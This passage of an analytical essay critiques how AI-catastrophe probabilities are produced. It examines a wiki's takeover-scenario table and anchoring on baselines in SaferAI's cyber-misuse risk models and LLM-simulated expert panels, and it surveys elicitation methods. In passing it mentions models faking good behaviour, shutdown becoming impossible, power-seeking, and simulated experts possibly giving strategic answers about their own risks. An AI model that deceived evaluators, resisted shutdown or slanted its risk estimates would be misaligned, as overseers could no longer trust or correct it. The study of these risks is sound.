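| Shutdown becomes impossible | 30% (15–50%) | 35% (20–55%) |
| AI systems reliably seek power | 50% (30–70%) | 55% (35–75%) |
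| Product of the central estimates | 0.52% | 1.0% |
| Product of the lower limits | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Product of the upper limits | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Overall range on the page | 5–25% | 5–25% |

Five of the six ranges extend exactly 20 points on either side of their central estimates. The exception, for shutdown, extends 15 points down and 20 up. The page doesn't explain what the ranges mean.

In April, the six central estimates were 35%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, spaced exactly five points apart. If someone had drawn each estimate at random from those six values, the chance of using all of them would be about 1.5%. The pattern deserves less weight than that if someone noticed it only afterwards. Still, it is what one would expect if a writer had ranked the conditions from least to most likely and spaced the estimates evenly, which requires far less knowledge than estimating six probabilities.

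Between January and April, every number in the table (six central estimates with their lower and upper limits) rose by exactly five points. The April page describes the table as updated with evidence from 2024 and 2025, and its evidence column is longer. But the new material covers subjects as different as experiments in which models faked good behaviour, the safety grades of AI companies, and the amount invested in AI. The changes multiply each condition's odds by between 1.22 and 1.26. It would be a remarkable coincidence if six bodies of evidence had almost the same strength and none of them widened or narrowed a range.

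Because the estimates form a ladder, moving each one up a step exactly doubles their product. The overall range stayed at 5–25%.

### From 1% to 5–25%

In January, the page attributed its 5–25% risk estimate to a simplified model in which several conditions must hold at once, but it did not show the multiplication. Its central estimates multiplied to about a tenth of the range's lower limit. The April version shows the calculation, which gives about 1.0%, but returns to 5–25% after listing three reasons why the true risk should be higher: the conditions may depend on each other, a catastrophe may not need all of them, and there may be several routes to catastrophe.

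These are real considerations, and it's possible to check how far each could raise the figure. In principle, dependence alone could raise it to as much as 35%, the probability of the least likely condition, because all six together can't be more likely than that. Suppose there's an even chance that all six probabilities are 20 points higher than stated or that all six are 20 points lower. The averages don't change, but the chance that all six conditions hold rises from 1.0% to 4.5%. This is quite strong dependence, and the result is still just below the page's range.

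A catastrophe that needs fewer conditions makes a larger difference, depending on which ones it can do without.

| Assumption about the April figures | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All six conditions are necessary and independent | 1.0% |
| Racing and ignored warnings are unnecessary | 3.5% |
| All six are necessary, and rise or fall together by 20 points | 4.5% |
| Any five of the six are enough | 8.4% |
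| Any five are enough, and all six rise or fall together | 18.5% |
| Any four of the six are enough | 29.5% |

The last three rows are generous, because some conditions are close to necessary for the catastrophe. For instance, if people can still shut the systems down, they may prevent it even when everything else has gone wrong. Dropping only racing and ignored warnings, which seem the least essential, gives 3.5%.

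Adding routes raises the total probability less. The page distinguishes a slow takeover from a fast one, but much the same conditions lead to both. Even if they were independent routes with a 1.0% chance each, their combined probability would be 2.1%. It would take five such routes to reach 5% and about 28 to reach 25%.

The stated reasons can produce a figure between 5% and 25%, and the range isn't absurd. But this requires particular assumptions about dependence and about which conditions are necessary, and the page states neither. The same assumptions would also have given different estimates in January and April. For example, if any five conditions were enough, the estimate would have risen from 5.1% to 8.4%. The range stayed the same while the product of its inputs doubled, so it probably did not come from those inputs.

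All three reasons push the estimate up, but the simple product also leaves out considerations that would push it down. It assumes that someone will build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe is certain once all six conditions hold. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true (an invented figure), the estimate would fall by about a third. Some conditions could also make others less likely. For example, if alignment proved obviously hard, people might be less likely to ignore the warning signs.

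The *Model Style Guide* may have encouraged this approach. It tells writers who multiply probabilities to add a caveat about correlation, as the April page does. But the guide applies to model pages and this is a scenario page, so the match may be a coincidence. Either way, adding a one-sentence caveat is easier than estimating each probability given the others, which requires five more judgements.

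### Agreement with the survey

Longterm Wiki describes the 5–25% range as consistent with a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% and whose average was 14.4%. But a table at the top of the same page gives the survey as the evidence for the range, and the range's lower limit is the survey's median. If the range came from the survey, the agreement between them is not independent support for the calculation.

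The page also mixes up two surveys. It dates the figures to 2023, but the link and the sample size in its list of sources, 738, are from the 2022 survey. In the data behind Longterm Wiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe*, last edited on 29 January 2026, a short description of the page combines the two figures into a "5-14% median probability". This makes a median and an average of the same answers look like the two ends of a range. A reader could easily mistake the gap between them for uncertainty about the risk, when it reflects how far a few high answers pulled up the average.

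Other details suggest that nobody checked the page closely. Its list of key links gives a comedy cartoon site as the scenario's official website and the article on the Tay Bridge disaster, a Scottish railway accident of 1879, as its Wikipedia page. Both links remained until April. The link for "2025 empirical evidence" of AI systems seeking power leads to a paper that first appeared in 2022. Such visible errors make it seem less likely that anyone checked the numbers carefully, though they don't show that the probabilities are wrong.

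The page gives several different probabilities for the catastrophe. An information box gives 10–25% beside the time frame 2024–2040, while the text gives 5–25% by 2100. If the box's probability applies to its time frame, the shorter period has the higher lower bound, even though any catastrophe by 2040 would also count as one by 2100. The page also gives 5% as the median expert estimate and 15–20% as the "median view". A reader could accurately quote the Longterm Wiki as giving 1%, 5%, 5–25%, 10–25% or 15–20%.

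### The wiki's numbers beside published estimates

The January version of the catastrophe page also lists estimates that other people have published, which makes a useful comparison:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, median | 5% |
| Survey of AI researchers, average | 14.4% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% |
| Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | more than 10% |
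| Metaculus forecasters | about 1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.3–1% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% |
| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | about 0% |

These figures come from EA Crux Project and may contain errors like those in its survey citation. They also answer somewhat different questions. Ord's figure, for example, is AI's part of a 16% total for all existential risks. But the figures differ in width and centre, and a reader can look up each source to check how its number was derived. The wiki's "baseline estimate" of 10–25% has no such source.

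Four of the nine estimates lie clearly outside 5–25%. They include those of the superforecasters and the Metaculus forecasters, the only two groups on the list whose forecasts are regularly scored, and neither estimate is above 1%. The wiki's range is therefore not a neutral summary of the list, though this doesn't show that it is too high. It fits the estimates from the survey, Hinton, Ord and perhaps Carlsmith, and leaves out those from everyone who is much more or much less worried.

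Lists that people compile can also repeat the same number. Four of the seven estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament's background material were 5%, so a repeated round number is weak evidence that a language model copied it.

### Copying, rounding or honest vagueness

Copying would explain why the 20-point margin in the catastrophe table matches the 10/30/50 example in the *Model Style Guide*, and why unrelated pages share a four-row form. But the wiki doesn't use the same width everywhere. The April catastrophe page gives ranges for how much seven measures, such as a treaty or mandatory safety testing, would reduce the risk. Three of the ranges are 20 points wide, two are 15 and two are 10. The direction of copying is also uncertain, since whoever wrote the guide may have taken the example from existing pages.

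Rounding explains other features of the numbers, such as the repeated range widths. The April page's ranges for the six conditions, the overall risk, the four-row form and the seven measures have 36 end points, and all but one are multiples of five. A person or language model working in steps of five has few widths to choose from and will often repeat them.

An honest but vague judge could produce much of the same table. Someone who thinks each condition is roughly as likely as not, and has no reason to be more certain about one than another, might well write "give or take 20 points" every time. Vagueness explains the changes between January and April less well, because a judge who can't distinguish 40% from 45% has little reason to raise all 18 numbers by five points. A language model told to update the table for worrying new evidence might do that, though no published record shows what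 instruction it received.

Three scenario pages and an index are also far too few to show how common any of these patterns is among some 550 pages. None of them is a model page, the type for which the *Model Style Guide* requires three to five weighted scenarios. A fair count would require a random sample of those pages and a record of every set of weights and every width, including those that fit no pattern.

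Even a complete count could not separate copying from rounding and vagueness, because all three lead to repeated numbers, but changing the guide could. Its editors could replace the sample values of 10%, 30% and 50% with 22%, 30% and 61%, then have the same model redraft the same pages from the same sources. If the model copies, lopsided ranges should appear. If it only rounds, the limits should remain multiples of five and the widths should still vary from row to row. If the margins stayed at 20 points under both versions of the guide, and also under a version with no sample values, that would suggest a habit of the model or real vagueness. Giving the model much better evidence on one of the six conditions would help to distinguish these two explanations, because if the vagueness is real, the model should narrow that range and leave the other five unchanged.

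## Structured risk models and ways to weaken a default

A structured risk model replaces one large judgement with several smaller ones. To estimate the damage from AI-assisted ransomware, an analyst estimates how many groups will attack, how often, how likely each attack is to succeed and how much a successful attack costs, then multiplies the four estimates. The analyst can anchor on a default at each step. If the defaults leave each estimate 20% too high, the product is about twice what it should be.

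SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published nine such models in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They sorted cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations, from hobbyists sending phishing emails to state hackers stealing secrets. For each one they set *baseline* values, which describe a world where attackers get no real help from AI. They drew these values from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and one specialist reviewed each model.

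For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the baseline had ten criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year. Victims paid 30% of the time, and the average payment was $550,000. If 5% of attempts succeeded (an invented figure), there would be 100 successful attacks and $16.5 million in ransoms a year.

The evidence about AI came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. They asked experts what value each factor would take if a given task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and a confidence level.

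Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part. They answered alone, discussed their answers online and then answered again. This took so much time that they covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers relied on five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A program then drew random values from the estimated ranges and combined them into a distribution of yearly damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

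The shape of the ranges affected some of those results. In two scenarios, espionage by elite state hackers and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder the attackers, but they also tended to replace lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones. For a baseline with a best guess of 2, a lower limit of 1 and an upper limit of 15, the researchers' formula for the average, (lower + 4 × best guess + upper)/6, gives 4. Reducing the upper limit to 3 lowers the average to 2, so a more symmetric range can halve the estimated risk without changing the best guess.

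### People and simulated experts

People and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the people did.

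Both groups had seen the baseline. The people received the full risk model, and the prompt for the simulated experts included the baseline values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) reproduces a version of that prompt, which instructs the model to check its answer against the baseline, both as a ratio and as a difference. Two groups that start from the same number and adjust it modestly will agree even if neither knows much about how AI affects crime.

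One way to judge the 6% is to ask how well a program would do by only repeating the baseline. The published reports don't include this comparison, but data from an earlier SaferAI pilot allow a rough version. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told every participant that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The table uses the individual final estimates published for four Cybench tasks. The times are those of the fastest human team.

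| Hardest task the AI can solve | Experts' average | Error from repeating 25% |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 27.7% | 2.7 points |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 35.6% | 10.6 points |
| Unbreakable (123 minutes) | 35.4% | 10.4 points |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes) | 48.2% | 23.2 points |

On the easiest task, the program would look like a good substitute for an expert. Agreement on the hardest tasks is much better evidence that it is one, and an average over all tasks mixes the stronger evidence with the weaker.

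The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task. This is a mistake under the rules of the question, because an AI that solves the harder task can also solve the easier ones. The human estimates rose more steadily, but the layout of the form may have contributed to this. Participants in the pilot, who saw the tasks in order of difficulty, said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time. Murray and colleagues suspect that seeing all the tasks at once had a similar effect on the nine experts in the later study.

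### Changing the baseline

SaferAI once altered some baseline values to test its review process. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe replacing three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, along with the reasons given for them. They warned the reviewer that the model might contain false values.

| Step in the attack | Original | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
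| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Too high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little too high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not a serious obstacle for attackers |

The reviewer objected to all three, which Murray and colleagues take as a sign that the process works. But he offered only one replacement figure, 60%, where the original was 50% and the false value was 85%. His figure was therefore 0.29 of the way from the original to the false value, similar to the anchoring effects in the experiments on people. One answer proves little, since 60% may have been his view all along. He had also been told to expect errors, which reviewers normally aren't. The cyber report lists anchoring on a finished baseline among its limitations.

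*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) unintentionally provides a stronger test by repeating both SaferAI studies with panels of simulated experts. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

The instructions for the ransom question were ambiguous. They listed the $550,000 average payment and the 30% payment rate, so a panellist could start from $550,000 or multiply the two and start from $165,000. Four of the five panellists in each panel started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all of them started from $550,000. The table shows the median first answers.

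| Panel | Easiest task: original → clarified | Hardest task: original → clarified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $180,000 → $575,000 | $220,000 → $700,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $175,000 → $575,000 | $575,000 → $1,000,000 |

The two possible starting points differ by a factor of 3.3, and GPT-5.1's answers differ by a factor of 3.2 on both tasks. The answers should differ, because the two readings describe different quantities. But with the same evidence about AI, the model's estimate for the easiest task was either 67% below the human median of $550,000 or 5% above it. How closely the model's estimates matched the human ones depended almost entirely on whether both started from the same number.

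Panels given the same baseline don't always agree. All of them read that there were ten criminal groups. For the hardest task, the human panel's final median was 30 groups and GPT-5.1's was 27, but Opus 4.1's was 175. The further a question went beyond known conditions, the more the estimate depended on the panel's view of AI.

### Do simulated experts use the evidence?

Lorenz and Fritz also kept the form fixed and changed the evidence. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the simulated experts predict it from the other agents' scores. With full information, the two frontier models' predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the average correlations fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on another benchmark, CyberGym.

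A forecaster who just repeats the average of the visible scores should produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. The named agents clearly gave the models something to reason about. But predicting a benchmark score from twenty similar scores is much easier than predicting how AI will change crime.

Another test by Lorenz and Fritz is harder to interpret. They repeated a 2019 study in which climate scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Adding measurements from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median for the year 2300, under high warming, from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new measurements were departures of only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres per ice sheet from the earlier trend. The model may have treated them as evidence that the ice was melting more slowly than feared, or the tiny numbers may have acted as anchors. Lorenz and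 Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

A proper test of the baseline would be cheap, since repeating the ransomware study cost Lorenz and Fritz about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. Some panels could receive half the usual baseline, others double, and a third set only the underlying crime data. A baseline is evidence, so the estimates should move somewhat, but not in full proportion when the evidence is poor. All three original entries in SaferAI's review test carry a warning that the source material is weak.

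*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, raises a different concern about simulated experts. These estimators come from the same family of systems as the AI under assessment. As such models become more capable, they could give biased or even strategic answers about their own risks. The report gives comparing different models a higher priority than comparing prompts.

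Lorenz and Fritz's results partly support that order. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different invented specialists played by one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same specialist played by two models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five specialists played by one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to a real panel. But clarifying one ambiguous question tripled GPT-5.1's ransom estimate, so it is at least as important to test prompts as to test models.

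### Procedures for questioning experts

SaferAI's human studies followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first answer privately, so that a confident speaker can't anchor the others. They then discuss the evidence and clear up misunderstandings. Finally, they revise their answers privately, and the organisers combine the results mathematically, so nobody has to give in to reach a consensus. For each quantity, experts state the lowest and highest plausible values, then their best guess, and then how confident they are that the true value lies between the limits. Giving the limits first should keep experts from setting them too close to their best guess.

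Murray and colleagues cite research by Anca Hanea and colleagues in which discussion improved accuracy. Their own pilot shows that discussion can both help and mislead. On the easiest task, one expert lowered an estimate from 75% to 30% after talking with the group, which may have corrected a misunderstanding. On the fourth task, the spread of estimates fell from 20 points to 5 in one group and from 3 points to 0 in the other, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25.

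The two groups had the same baseline and materials. One reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware work is too messy for puzzle-solving to matter much. Agreement grew within each group, but around different answers, so a study with only one group would have hidden most of the uncertainty.

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which also begins with limits. Each expert privately sets plausible lower and upper limits, then a median, and then usually the quartiles. After discussion, the group agrees on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing everyone. Soll and Klayman's finding that people give better ranges when asked for each limit separately supports part of this procedure. Few studies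 directly compare the whole of SHELF with simpler methods, and its final consensus can hide the kind of split that appeared in the pilot.

Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions from their field whose answers the organisers know. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. They get more weight if the true values fall inside their ranges about as often as the percentiles imply, and if the ranges are narrow. An expert who copies the same wide range every time would get little weight.

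In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better overall in 26 studies, mainly because they gave narrower ranges, though these ranges were somewhat less well calibrated than those from equal weights.

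Suitable test questions for AI catastrophes are hard to find. Organisers could use next year's benchmark results, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk. Weighting those forecasters by accuracy would therefore have changed their average risk estimate very little.

### Asking what would change the forecast

An analyst who copied a probability from a template may not know what evidence should change it. *Conditional trees* require forecasters to specify that evidence. Forecasters name events that could happen sooner than the final outcome, estimate how likely each one is, and give the probability of the final outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't.

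Suppose a forecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 1% and gives a warning event a 10% chance. If the event would raise the estimate to 5.5%, its absence must lower the estimate to 0.5%, since 10% × 5.5% + 90% × 0.5% = 1%. A forecaster who simply doubled the estimate if the event happened and halved it if it didn't would get an average of 0.65% instead of 1%, which would show that they had used a shortcut.

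The expected change measures how useful the question is. In this example the estimate moves by 0.9 points on average. An event with a 1% chance that would raise the risk to 20% sounds more alarming, but it moves the estimate by only about 0.4 points on average, because it probably won't happen.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged a selection of these alongside ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. Among questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

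The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. It scored 6.3% of the highest possible value, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. Even a very good question would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. Platforms choose questions for general interest, so beating them on this measure is not a very demanding test.

McCaslin and colleagues' scores depend on how forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether those expectations are right until the first questions resolve in 2030. The probabilities were small and the forecasters had to answer quickly, so defaults could have affected the conditional estimates too. The method is most useful for checking whether someone has thought about a number, and it takes many hours of interviews and question writing.

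### Practical remedies

Asking for the same probability with several partitions works well for detecting a problem but less well for fixing it. In the earlier example, lists of two and three outcomes turned a 4% risk into 17.8% and 12.8%. Averaging those answers gives 15.3%, almost four times too high, because both lists push the estimate up. Clemen and Ulu's proposed correction by subtraction could do better, but the evidence for it is preliminary.

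An explicit "other" row makes a list complete, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will put too little probability in it. Structured models can also leave out unlisted routes to failure. Engineers often add a *leak* term to cover them, but Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of causing failure, the total is 19%, and a leak of 5% would raise it to 23%. Requiring the analyst to answer a separate question about unlisted routes before seeing the total would at least make the omission visible.

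Analysts who write rare risks as odds can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, which they can't do with whole percentages. But the public's estimates of extinction risk changed enormously when a survey switched to odds with example probabilities, and there is no evidence of which version was more accurate. An organisation that adopts odds should leave out the examples or vary them at random between analysts.

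Hiding earlier estimates has a clearer rationale. In Lorenz and Fritz's first ransom test, one Opus 4.1 panellist read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After reading that the panel's average was $254,000, it treated its answer as an outlier and lowered it to $275,000, so the feedback nearly eliminated the panel's only correct reading.

Hiding everything would waste useful information. An assessor could show analysts the crime data and incident reports first, then collect their estimates before revealing the official baseline. The cyber report suggests a more thorough version, in which several experts build their own models and then look for a consensus. This version would cost more, and SaferAI has not tested it.

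Recording the template beside each number lets others find the cause of an odd result, though it doesn't change the number. The record should include the exact wording, any sample values, the list of outcomes and the model version. Written explanations aren't enough. The Opus 4.1 panellists never mentioned $165,000 in theirs, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only because they had kept the model's reasoning. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend tracking the evidence and confidence behind every assumption, and updating a risk model when that evidence changes, not only on fixed dates.

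Sometimes the best choice is to publish no number. If an analyst's answer changes tenfold with the form, a percentage mostly reflects which form the analyst used. A ranking may stay the same even when the percentages change. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which safety measure would help most. But a regulator can't use a ranking to determine whether a risk is below a legal limit, and as Millett argued, readers who get no probabilities may supply their own without saying so.

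### The case for a standard form

Regulators need to compare assessments from different companies, which is difficult if every company invents its own layout. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues warn that even when two groups model the same scenario, different structures make their results hard to compare. They suggest shared building blocks, such as common lists of the steps in an attack.

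The linear model strengthens this argument. Suppose one company faces a 2% risk and another an 8% risk, and w is 0.7 for both. If the first company uses two outcomes and the second uses ten, they report 16.4% and 8.6%, and the safer company looks more dangerous. If both use three outcomes, they report 11.4% and 15.6%. The order is now right, but the second company's reported risk is less than one and a half times the first's, although its actual risk is four times as high.

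Comparisons are therefore more reliable when analysts use a standard form than when they choose their own layouts, though the form can't restore the size of the differences. The form could fix the definition of harm, the time frame, the units and the list of outcomes, and leave every probability and range blank. Where a worked example is necessary, the organisation could randomly assign analysts different sample values and record who saw which. It could then measure how much those values influence estimates each time the form is used.
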